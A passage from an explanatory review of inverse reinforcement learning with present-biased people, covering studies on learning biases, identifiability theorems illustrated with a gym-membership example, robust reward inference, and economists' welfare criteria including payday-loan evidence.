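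A nearly correct model of the agent did not always improve on standard IRL. The paper has two versions of the agent, which differ in whether the impulsive system anticipates the reflective system's restraint. When the algorithm wrongly assumed no anticipation, it made the same mistake as standard IRL. When it wrongly assumed anticipation, it still ranked the snacks correctly for both systems. The model was also difficult to fit because local search methods got stuck on poor answers.

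### Learning the bias from data

A designer who doesn't know which bias a person has might let an algorithm learn it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but works through the last few nights and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an algorithm that assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night.

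An observer cannot infer both a person's reward and their way of planning from behaviour alone, so Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Their first method also assumes that the observer knows the reward in some of these tasks. It trains a neural network to imitate the person's planning on those tasks, then holds the network fixed and adjusts the reward for each remaining task until the network's behaviour matches the person's. Their second method needs no known rewards but assumes that the person is close to rational. It starts from a network trained to plan perfectly, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

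They tested both methods on simulated people in random mazes, using 8,000 demonstrations for each kind of person. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an assistant would earn if it planned perfectly with the inferred reward. The first three columns give results from the neural network, and the last gives results from an exact planning calculation that assumes the person is rational.

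| Simulated person | Network, assumes rational with random errors | Network, learns the bias with known rewards | Network, learns the bias without them | Exact planner, assumes rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Naive | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Sophisticated | 77% | 92% | 88% | 97% |
| Naive, with random errors | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Sophisticated, with random errors | 75% | 99% | 77% | 48% |
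| Average of all 12 kinds | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the bias helps much less than using an imprecise neural planner hurts. This is true for the simulated people who made no random errors. They usually ended up at or near the best square, so the observer could find it even with the wrong assumption about their bias, as long as the planning was exact. For time-inconsistent people who also made random errors, learning the bias from known rewards did about twice as well as exact planning. These results are arguably more relevant, since real people make errors.

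The need for known rewards is a bigger obstacle. An experimenter can pay people to reach a square in a maze, but an observer rarely knows what someone wanted from an evening at home. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, so a bias learned from mazes may not apply to choices about food.

### How a bias can help the observer

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, find that some biased people reveal more about their preferences than perfectly rational people do. Suppose a large reward worth 4 is far away and a small one, worth either 1 or 0, is close. A rational person walks to the large reward in either case, so an observer cannot tell what the small one is worth. A person who plans only a few steps ahead goes to the small reward only if it is worth 1, so an observer who knows about this short-sightedness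 can infer its value.

The same happened in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake when the reward for speed was high enough and merged otherwise, so the observer learned half of what there was to learn.

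Random errors can help for a similar reason. A person who always takes the better option reveals only which one is better. If someone instead makes errors that follow the Boltzmann-rational rule, how often they take the worse option also shows how much worse it is.

Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of bias, including hyperbolic discounting, in small random environments. With enough data, every kind except one resembling loss aversion made behaviour more informative about rewards, at some strength, than perfectly rational behaviour. At many other strengths, bias made rewards harder to infer, so the result does not mean that a typical present-biased person is easier to understand.

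The benefit also depends on using the right model. When Chan and colleagues assumed that biased people were rational apart from random errors, the inferences were sometimes worse than keeping the initial guess. For instance, if a short-sighted person takes a small reward close by without considering a large one farther away, such an algorithm infers that the large one cannot be worth much more. Knowing the kind of bias, even without its strength, was often enough to do much better. Assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness was also better than assuming none, whereas in the two-system result a similar mistake was as bad as ignoring the bias.

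### How much damage a wrong model does

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much the model's errors distort the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a model can be almost perfect in every situation and still lead to a very wrong reward. But the proof relies on a person who deviates from the model at precisely the actions the observer recorded, which is unlikely.

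They also prove a reassuring result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for chocolate rises, a person who has come to prefer it to vanilla must never switch back. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person.

The model's error is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far its choice probabilities are from the person's. The constant c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the reward. Improving the model therefore lowers the upper bound on the error in the inferred reward. The condition can fail even in simple navigation problems, and an observer who relied on the result then could infer a badly wrong reward without knowing it.

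Hong and colleagues also show that the model's error is at most proportional to the error in the assumed discount factor, but this limit is very loose. Suppose a person has five possible actions and rewards of at most 1, and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 when the true one is 0.9. The limit on the model's error is then 900. By comparison, a model that gave a one-in-a-million chance to the action a person always takes would have an error of about 14. The result also covers only people who discount at a constant rate, so it does not apply to anyone whose plans change as the moment arrives.

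Their experiments are more informative about the size of the error. In simulated mazes, small errors in the assumed discount factor led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player guides a spacecraft to a landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then inferred the pad's location from the imitator's behaviour, using models that ranged from a near-perfect player to the imitator itself. The closer the model was to the imitator, the more accurate the inferred location was.

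This evidence comes from real people, and the true answer was known from the game. But the players' bias concerned physics rather than time, and they wanted to land on the pad throughout. Someone who plans to eat at the café and then wants donuts at the door has no such constant goal for an observer to infer.

Hong and colleagues' optimism is compatible with Chan and colleagues' warning because a small error in the model usually does little harm, but treating a strongly biased person as rational is a large error.

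### Data from real people

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes both fields as inferring preferences on the assumption that people are rational. The largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24% but did not try to measure present bias.

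Some recent methods estimate how individuals treat the future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 method by Yao and colleagues that infers a separate constant discount rate for each agent and a reward they all share. Kim, Jeong and colleagues' own method infers how far ahead a person plans, and lets this vary from moment to moment. They applied it to 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 driving on a simulated highway.

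Kim and colleagues build on adversarial IRL by training several imitators instead of one. The imitators share one reward, but each adds it up over a different number of steps and estimates the value of everything after that. In the driving task, these horizons ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Another network then learns how much weight to give each imitator in each situation. On new episodes, the method's top prediction matched what people did 65% of the time on foot and 72% in the car, compared with 55% and 63% for standard adversarial IRL.

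Better predictions do not show that the inferred reward is more accurate. A program that copied people's actions without inferring any reward predicted even better, at 69% and 79%. To explain why accuracy can mislead, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work would be right on 99 of the 100 days. In Kim and colleagues' study, the new reward closely resembled the standard one, with average correlations of about 0.75 on foot and 0.86 in the car. Rewards from two runs of the same method were only slightly more alike, so most of the improvement in prediction probably came from a better model of how people plan.

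The inferred foresight does not measure present bias either, because a driver who looks three seconds ahead may be unable to predict the traffic beyond that, however much she cares about arriving safely. To test whether the inferred planning depth measures foresight at all, Kim and colleagues suggest checking whether it falls when people are put under time pressure.

Except in some tests with simulated learners, all these methods also treat a person's way of choosing as fixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this point about earlier work, including that of Evans and colleagues. A naive woman who has given in at the donut shop several times may learn to take the long route. An algorithm that fits one type of agent to all her walks would have to treat either her early trips or her later ones as mistakes.

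## What inverse reinforcement learning cannot recover from such behaviour

The algorithms in the last section had limited data and often a wrong model of the person. Skalse and Abate consider an observer with neither problem. This observer knows how steeply a person discounts the future and whether she foresees her own changes of mind, and has watched her long enough to know the exact probability of each choice. Skalse and Abate prove that even this observer usually cannot work out what the person would do if she were more patient.

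### Three policies for joining a gym

In Skalse and Abate's example, a person outside a gym can buy a membership or go home. If she buys one, she can exercise or go home. If she exercises, she enjoys the benefits one step later. Her rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits and 0 for going home. She discounts hyperbolically, weighting a reward t steps away by D(t) = 1/(1 + t).

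Outside the gym, the plan to buy a membership, exercise and enjoy the benefits is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to her, which beats going home. Once she has the membership, exercising comes next and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would now rather go home.

A policy is a rule for choosing in every situation. Skalse and Abate define three that handle this conflict differently.

| Policy | How it chooses | What Ruth does |
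|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Keeps to the plan that looked best at the start | Buys and exercises |
| Naive | Makes a new best plan at every step and takes its first action | Buys, then goes home |
| Sophisticated | Takes the action that is best given what she will really do later | Goes home at once |

At a constant discount rate, all three policies would be the same.

Skalse and Abate use a Boltzmann-rational version of each policy to allow for mistakes. A naive Ruth values buying at 1, because she expects to exercise, but once she has the membership she values exercising at −1. She values going home at 0 both times. With α = 1, she buys the membership 73% of the time and, having bought it, exercises 27% of the time.

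### Another woman who makes the same choices

Suppose Nina is also naive and discounts as Ruth does, but her rewards are 1 for buying, −1.5 for exercising, 1 for enjoying the benefits and 0 for going home. She likes the feeling of having joined and gets little from the exercise. Outside the gym, her best plan is to buy and go home, which is worth 1. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −1.5 + 1/2 = −1.

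| | Ruth | Nina |
|---|---|---|
| Value of buying | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, once she has bought | −1 | −1 |
| The same without discounting | 14 | −0.5 |

Nina therefore also buys 73% of the time and then exercises 27% of the time. After exercising, neither woman has a choice to make, so the observer never sees that one enjoys the benefits thirty times as much as the other. Yet if both were patient, Ruth would exercise and Nina would go home, so an assistant that nagged both to exercise would help Ruth but bother Nina.

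Many other rewards fit the same choices. If enjoying the benefits is worth y, a reward of −1 − y/2 for exercising produces the same choices inside the gym, whatever y is. The observer can then adjust the reward for buying to match the choices outside. Without discounting, exercising is worth y/2 − 1, which could be any number.

The problem remains when people are sophisticated, meaning that they foresee their own future choices. If both women are sophisticated and Nina's reward for buying is −1 instead of 1, each values buying at −1 and, once inside, exercising at −1, so they still choose alike. But if they were patient, Ruth would gain 13 in total from joining and exercising, while Nina would be right to stay away.

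### What behaviour does determine

An earlier section described potential shaping, a change to the rewards that leaves the behaviour of someone with a constant discount rate unchanged. Skalse and Abate generalise it to any discount function. Let Q(s, a) be the value that a naive person, or a sophisticated one, places on action a in state s. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when some function Φ satisfies

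Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for every state and action. Behaviour shows how much better one action seems than another in the same state, and nothing more. For Ruth and the original Nina, Φ is 0 in both places where they have a choice and 29 in the state after exercising, where they have none.

Unlike ordinary shaping, the general form has no simple formula for the altered rewards, but Skalse and Abate prove that a suitable reward function exists for every Φ, and they construct it by working backwards from the end. To get from Ruth to Nina, we first cut the enjoyment from 30 to 1. We then raise the reward for exercising to −1.5, so that exercising is still worth −1 inside the gym. The plan to exercise now adds nothing to the value of joining, so we raise the reward for buying to 1.

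Their next theorem concerns an observer who infers a person's rewards from her behaviour under one discount function, D₁, and uses them to predict her behaviour under another, D₂. Unless D₁(1) = D₂(1), every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour under D₁ but different behaviour under D₂. This holds in any task that ends within a fixed number of steps, provided her actions affect the chance of reaching at least one state before the end, as they do in nearly every task of interest.

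The proof starts with a state that Ruth can influence, such as having a membership. It adds x to the reward for entering that state and subtracts x/D₁(1) from the reward for everything she does there. Ruth gives the next step a weight of 1/2, so the observer could add 20 to her reward for buying and subtract 40 from her rewards for exercising and for going home with a membership. The value of joining would stay the same to her. Without discounting, though, the changes lower that value by 20, so a patient Ruth would lose 7 by joining instead of gaining 13.

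The theorem always applies to predictions of what someone would do without present bias, because removing the bias raises the next period's weight from βδ to δ.

Matching the one-step weights does not solve the problem either. A constant δ of 0.5 gives the next step the same weight as Ruth's and Nina's discount function does, but it gives the step after that a weight of 1/4 instead of 1/3. With that δ, Ruth would therefore go home at once and Nina would still buy a membership. Skalse and Abate prove that if two discount functions differ at any delay short enough to matter, the problem arises in at least some environments.

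### How far the theorems reach

The tasks must be episodic, meaning that they end within a fixed number of steps. Hyperbolic weights fall so slowly that their sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, is infinite, so an endless task might have no finite value. A person never returns to the same state in an episodic task, so a model of a weekly gym habit must treat each week as a new state and stop at some last week. The exact description of what behaviour determines also covers only naive and sophisticated people. Skalse and Abate leave open the case of a resolute person, who may act differently in the same state depending on how long ago she made her plan, although the theorem about changing the discount function includes her.

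A real observer would have to estimate the discount function and would know less, so assuming it is known makes the result a stronger warning. But the result also allows the rewards to take any value, which weakens the warning. Most observers would doubt that anyone gets a reward of 19 from buying a gym membership and then loses 40 by going home with it.

### When the observer has the discount rate wrong

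Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an observer who correctly assumes a constant discount rate but gets its value wrong. They proved that any error, however small, can lead the observer to infer rewards under which the best behaviour is different from what it is under the true rewards. They presumed that a nearly correct rate would still give nearly correct results.

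*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if the observer assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 away from the true one. The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

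This happens because of potential shaping. In the earlier employment example, suppose a person's true δ is 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.91. The inferred rewards might add 1,000 for being employed and subtract 910 from every action certain to lead there. At her true δ, the future 1,000 is worth only 900, so every such action carries a false penalty of 10. Changes a hundred times as large would make the penalty 1,000, and her behaviour does not limit how large they can be.

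This is a worst case, and an algorithm that favours small rewards should avoid much of the damage. In Hong and colleagues' mazes, small errors in the discount factor did little harm, measured by the squared difference between the rewards. Skalse and Abate object to this measure because two sets of tiny rewards with opposite signs count as close, yet they rank every policy in opposite orders. If only one step in a task earns any reward, the discount rate does not affect which behaviour is best, so a wrong rate does no harm of this kind.

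The same theorem holds for an observer who is slightly wrong about where actions lead. An observer who doesn't know that a woman is short of cash can make this mistake by assuming she will get a membership if she asks for one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also cite work by Freedman and colleagues, who found that wrong assumptions about which options a person had can be catastrophic for the inference.

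Errors about how random a person's choices are do much less harm. An observer who uses the Boltzmann-rational model with the wrong α will still rank all policies correctly. To learn only which behaviour is best, it is enough that the person takes the best action in each state more often than any other. Present bias violates that condition. Once Ruth has joined, exercising is her best action when judged without discounting, but she goes home 73% of the time.

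Skalse and Abate have not extended the theorem about small errors to hyperbolic discounters. But a large error can reverse the sign of the answer, as it does in the gym example. An observer who assumed that Ruth did not discount at all would conclude from her choices inside the gym that exercise leaves her 1 worse off, when without discounting it would leave her 14 better off. The careful observer would not get a single answer.

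### When the observer does not know how she chooses

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the person makes choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of her biases. An observer who sees behaviour π looks for pairs (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

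For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner could ignore the rewards and produce the behaviour regardless. An earlier result on corrupted rewards also applies here. It implies that whatever an assistant does, its loss under some reward function it cannot rule out is at least half the largest possible loss.

If Ruth always buys a membership and then goes home, too many explanations fit her behaviour. Scientists often handle this problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not pick out the right pair of planner and rewards when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

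| Planner | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Ignores rewards, always buys and then goes home | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Naive hyperbolic discounter | Ruth's rewards |
| Naive hyperbolic discounter who seeks the lowest total | Ruth's rewards with every sign reversed |

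An explanation of Ruth's behaviour consists of a planner and a set of rewards. Running the planner on the rewards reproduces her behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. A planner that ignores rewards, or a reward for doing whatever she does, needs little beyond that description, so explanations that don't identify her preferences are among the simplest. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the rewards leaves the behaviour unchanged and takes only a few extra characters. Choosing the simplest explanation is therefore not a reliable way to distinguish what Ruth wants from the exact opposite.

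Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable explanation is longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. This is a conjecture, supported by examples of how much people's judgments of rationality vary, and the sign-reversal result does not depend on it. They don't think other measures of simplicity would help. They considered counting a program's running time and requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complex, but they expect similar tricks to work against both. The result does depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right answer is a single character, but they would need to know the right answer first.

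Watching Ruth in more places would not solve this problem, because the same tricks work even on a complete account of what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply them. They think people already share such assumptions, because people judge one another's motives all the time and often agree.

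Inference is still possible despite the theorem, since hardly anyone would seriously propose that people seek the opposite of what they want. But the assumptions deserve as much scrutiny as the data. Shah and colleagues, whose work was described in the last section, assumed that people are close to rational. This assumption rules out the sign-reversed explanation, but it also favours Nina's rewards over Ruth's, because a patient woman with Nina's rewards would buy a membership and go home. An observer who relied on it would conclude that Ruth does not much care about exercise.

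### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the answer

A modest assumption about what people value can sometimes settle the question. Suppose the observer knows that the woman is naive and discounts as Ruth does, that going home is worth 0 both times, and that nobody gets a positive reward from paying for a gym membership. Then she can value joining at 1 only if she expects to exercise. The benefits of exercising must be worth at least 18 to her, and a patient version of her would gain at least 8 by exercising once she had joined. This rules out Nina. Skalse and Abate warn that such assumptions help only if they permit the true rewards, and this one may not, because some people may well enjoy signing up.

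Observing the same person in several environments can also help. Suppose exercise at another gym pays off after two steps instead of one. Once inside, Ruth values exercising there at −16 + 30/3 = −6, and Nina at −1.5 + 1/3, or about −1.2. Ruth would exercise about 0.2% of the time and Nina about 24%. The observer can combine Ruth's choices at the two gyms to calculate that she values the benefits at 30. Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for people with constant discount rates, combining environments reduces the ambiguity. The method works here only if the women's rewards and discounting are the same in both gyms, an assumption much like economists' exclusion restrictions.

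In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) list two other remedies, demonstrations from several people and additional human feedback, but note that this information is not always available.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision may distinguish between explanations that fit her actions equally well. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his manner that he has the better hand. The same call is consistent with exactly opposite rewards. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. They would still have to know what each variable stood for, and finding the equivalent in a human brain is much harder.

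### Acting on a set of possible rewards

When several reward functions remain possible, the observer can rank them or plan for all of them. Lazzati and colleagues rank them by how far the person's behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour under each one. They introduced this score because learning the exact set of rewards that fit takes too much data when there are many possible states. The score works well for experts who are nearly optimal. But if Ruth buys a membership and goes home, she gets −1 when she could have got 13 under her own rewards, a shortfall of 14. The shortfall is 0 under Nina's rewards, so an observer who trusted the score would choose Nina's. The framework also lets the observer specify the size of the shortfall, which would correct the error if the observer already knew how much reward Ruth lost because of her bias.

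Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, plan for the whole set. They treat each piece of evidence, such as a demonstration or a comparison, as a set of rewards consistent with it, and keep only the rewards that belong to every set. Most existing algorithms then pick one of these arbitrarily and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the action x whose worst possible loss is smallest:

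minimise over x the maximum over R of loss(R, x).

Suppose an assistant knows that a new gym member is either Ruth or Nina, and must either hold her to her plan to exercise or let her go home. If outcomes are judged without discounting, holding her to the plan loses 0.5 if she is Nina, and letting her go loses 14 if she is Ruth. The robust choice is therefore to hold her to the plan. Lazzati and Metelli call the remaining worst-case loss, here 0.5, the uninformativeness of the evidence. This loss depends on what the evidence is used for. If the assistant instead had to state how much she would gain from exercising, its safest answer would be 6.75, which could be wrong by 7.25.

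The most robust reward function may not fit the evidence. If Ruth's and Nina's rewards are the only candidates, the reward function halfway between them minimises the largest possible distance from the true one. But a naive woman with that reward function would value joining at about 0.79, not 1, so she would buy a membership slightly less often than either Ruth or Nina.

Lazzati and Metelli also present an efficient algorithm for judging which of two policies a person prefers, and illustrate it with a small experiment. Their list of types of evidence omits choices by present-biased people, although the framework could include them.

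The robust approach has a harder problem, which is that its answer depends on the most extreme rewards the observer considers. If the benefits of exercise could be worth anything from −30 to 30, the value of exercising without discounting would range from −16 to 14. Holding her to the plan could then lose as much as 16, compared with 14 for letting her go home, so the assistant should let her go. The observer has to choose the limits on these rewards because her behaviour does not determine them.

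These calculations also measure every loss by what a patient woman would want. Making either Ruth or Nina exercise leaves her worse off by 1 if we use the values she has once she is inside the gym.

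## Deciding which of a person's conflicting preferences counts

When Ruth buys the gym membership, she wants to exercise later, but once she is inside the gym, she wants to go home, so an assistant cannot follow both preferences. If it knew her present bias (β) and discount factor (δ) exactly, it could predict what she will choose at each date, but someone would still have to decide which of her choices shows what is good for her.

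The present-biased woman choosing between two sums of money (β = 0.9, δ = 1) is a simpler case. She plans to wait for 110 in two months rather than take 100 in one, but after one month she takes the 100.

### Siding with the plan

Many economists, including O'Donoghue and Rabin, treat her plan as the preference that counts. They use the long-run criterion, which measures her welfare with her own δ but sets β to 1. By this standard, she is 10 better off if she waits.

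The best argument for the criterion is that she agrees with it on every date but one. If asked a year, a month or a day ahead, she would choose to wait for the larger sum. Even on the day itself, she would wait for the larger of any two sums if both were in the future.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe the opposite view, that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them and overthink it from a distance. Plans can also depend on passing moods. In Read and van Leeuwen's experiment, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungry, than after lunch, regardless of when it would be delivered.

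Asking the woman which of her choices should count would not settle the matter. Bernheim and Rangel point out that she would have to answer in advance, so her answer would be another plan made before the reward is available. Asking her whether that answer should count would raise the same problem.

### Counting only what she never reverses

Bernheim and Rangel propose a rule that favors neither preference: x is better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. The woman chooses the 110 in advance and the 100 on the day, so the rule leaves the two sums unranked. If the later sum were 115, she would wait even on the day, because 115 × 0.9 is 103.5, so the rule would count waiting as better for her. If it were 99, she would always take the 100. Any later sum between 100 and about 111 leaves the pair unranked.

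Bernheim and Rangel treat the date of choosing as a circumstance of the choice, not as part of what she gets. If "100 chosen in advance" and "100 chosen on the day" were different options, she would never contradict herself. But they argue that anyone deciding on her behalf could then learn nothing from her choices, because that person can only give her "100 chosen by someone else".

They prove that the rule never ranks options in a circle, and that no other rule ranks more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice. They also derive an exact test for a sophisticated person with present bias. Plan A is better than plan B only if A's value with weights of 1, βδ, (βδ)² and so on, which apply β again in every period, is higher than B's value with the usual weights of 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. The 110 in two months is then worth 110 × 0.81, or 89.1, slightly less than the 100 in one month, which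 is worth 90.

This makes the rule very cautious when periods are short. Suppose a sophisticated woman has a daily β of 0.95 and a δ of 1. She can take 100 tomorrow, on day 1, or wait while the offer grows by 5.2% a day to about 435 on day 30. On day 29 she would take the money rather than wait for the last increase. She foresees this on day 28, so she would take the money then, and the same reasoning applies on every earlier day. She therefore takes the 100 on day 1, and the rule cannot rank 435 above it. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that in such cases their rule may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement saving.

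An older approach treats the person at each date as a separate self and counts a change as an improvement only if every self agrees. Economists who apply it usually assume that each self ignores the past. Bernheim and Rangel note that, under this assumption, saving everything for the last period of life counts as optimal even for someone with no present bias.

### Setting aside mistaken choices

To get more rankings, Bernheim and Rangel let an observer discard choices that a person made while misunderstanding her options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look the wrong way and step in front of a car, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. Evidence of the misunderstanding has to come from outside the choice, such as from a test of what the person knew or from research on attention and memory. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that repeated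 drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the user sees cues associated with the drug. They would therefore disregard choices made near those cues and rely on choices made away from them.

This does not obviously help with present bias. A woman who takes 100 when the day comes knows that she is giving up 110 a month later. If she is naive, her mistake comes earlier, when she refuses a guaranteed 101 in two months because she wrongly expects to wait for the 110. She then ends up with the 100. An observer could discard her refusal because it depends on a false forecast, but would still have no reason to discard her impulsive choice of the 100.

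Bernheim and Rangel also suggest discarding all choices except those in which a person commits to a whole plan at once. This changes nothing for the two sums, because in a month she could still commit to the 100. But it matters when she is dividing a lifetime budget. She must choose today between plans that differ in what she spends today, so her view today decides which plan is best. If "today" is a short period, the result is close to the long-run criterion. The weakness of this approach is that any behaviour looks coherent if the observer considers a narrow enough part of it, and Bernheim and Rangel admit they have no general definition of "too narrow".

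### Is there a rational person underneath?

Both the long-run criterion and the removal of mistakes can suggest that a person has consistent preferences beneath her errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that she may not have such preferences. They argue that economists who try to recover them imagine a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe this agent exists.

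In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who received a mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while those who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems unreasonable, but it does not show which figure is right, or whether either is.

They also imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe but also has complete information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but not how to weigh health against enjoyment. If his reasons don't settle how to weigh them, he makes no error by taking whichever is more prominent. Correcting Joe's reasoning might therefore reveal no preference between the two.

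Setting β to 1 is open to the same objection, because it treats β as a fault and δ as what the person really wants. The best reply is that the woman made the plan herself, and if she pays to protect it, she shows that she cares about it. Infante and colleagues accept that a model with two conflicting systems may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. They also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for identical energy because the tariffs are confusing. Their objection is therefore stronger against an observer who invents a plan for Joe than against one who helps a person keep a plan of her own.

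They suggest two alternatives. An economist could value people's opportunities without asking which preferences lie behind their choices, as Sugden has proposed. On that view, the woman should be free to take either sum. Or an economist could keep using consistent preferences as a simplification, without claiming to have found them in anyone's mind.

The answer may also depend on whom the decision-maker works for. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) distinguish an AI agent that acts as a proxy, copying its user's attitude to risk, from one that acts as a tool, with an attitude to risk that its developer sets to get good outcomes. Designers face a similar decision about impatience, but a proxy for the woman with the two sums would still need to know which of her choices to copy.

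### Learning from people who do not switch

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) start with people whose choices do not conflict. Suppose 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% when they have to opt out. If the default only pulls people towards itself, 40% would agree under either policy, 35% would refuse under either, and the other 25% follow the default. Of the 75% who choose consistently, 53% (40/75) prefer to share their data. The company can calculate this without seeing any customer choose under both policies, as long as it assigns the policies at random.

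Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose consistently choose what they prefer. The data then show only that between 40% and 65% of the whole population prefer to share. Getting a single figure requires a further assumption about the people who switch, for example that they have the same preferences as consistent people of the same age and education. Goldin and Reck warn that this kind of assumption often fails. People who would lose a lot by following a default, for example, have more reason to make the effort to reject it.

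The date of choosing can also be treated as a frame. Suppose 40% of people wait for 110 when they could have 100 immediately, and 65% wait when both sums lie in the future. If everyone in the first group also waits in the second case, 35% never wait, and the remaining 25% plan to wait but take the 100 on the day. Among the 75% who choose consistently, 53% prefer the 110. That share cannot also hold for the 25% who switch, because all of them prefer the 110 if their plans count, and none of them do if their choices on the day count.

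A savings scheme with 100 such members shows how much the criterion matters. The scheme must either pay each member 100 in one month or hold the money and pay each member 110 in two months. The aim is to choose the option that is better for more members.

| Criterion | Better off with the 110 | Better off with the 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run criterion | 65 | 35 | Hold the money |
| Choices on the day | 40 | 60 | Pay early |
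| Bernheim and Rangel's rule | 40 | 35, with 25 unranked | Undecided |
| Goldin and Reck's consistent people | 40 of 75 | 35 of 75 | Hold the money, narrowly |
| Sugden's opportunities | Not asked | Not asked | Let each member choose |

The fourth row is also correct only if nobody has the opposite of present bias, and some people at Berkeley did. Goldin and Reck show that if some people switch in the unexpected direction, the true share of consistent people who prefer the 110 is at least 53%, so the majority would still favour holding the money.

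A more serious problem is that people can choose consistently for reasons other than their preferences. A woman who is short of cash in both months takes the earlier sum every time, so the scheme would record her as preferring it. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their approach detects only mistakes caused by the frame that varies. If the scheme varied the default but always offered the 100 immediately, it would not detect present bias.

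### What payday borrowers expected

The difference between an impulse and a mistaken forecast matters for payday loans, which are small loans due on the borrower's next payday. A typical loan in the United States costs $15 for every $100 borrowed for two weeks, or 391% a year, and most borrowers soon take another. Critics say borrowers do not expect this. Eighteen states had effectively banned the loans by 2019.

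Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, tested the critics' claim at 41 shops of a large lender in Indiana. In early 2019 they asked customers taking out loans how likely they were to borrow from any payday lender in the next eight weeks, then checked the answers against a state database of all payday loans. The main analysis covers 1,205 people.

Borrowers who received no incentive to stay out of debt predicted, on average, a 70% chance that they would borrow again, and 74% did. Before releasing the results, Allcott and colleagues asked 103 experts to predict them, and the average expert expected borrowers to underestimate the chance by 30 percentage points; the actual gap was 4. Inexperienced borrowers, the roughly one quarter of the sample who had taken three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, underestimated the chance by 20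 points, while the rest were right on average.

Allcott and colleagues also tested whether borrowers wanted to change their own behaviour. They offered a choice between a fixed sum and $100 payable only if the person took no payday loan for eight weeks. Suppose a woman expects this reward to cut her chance of borrowing from 70% to 50%. Her 50% chance of collecting it is worth $50, but she sometimes has to give up a loan she wanted, which costs her about $10 on average. If she has no present bias and does not mind risk, the reward is worth about $40 to her. If she would choose it over a fixed sum larger than that, she must value the extra pressure not to borrow.

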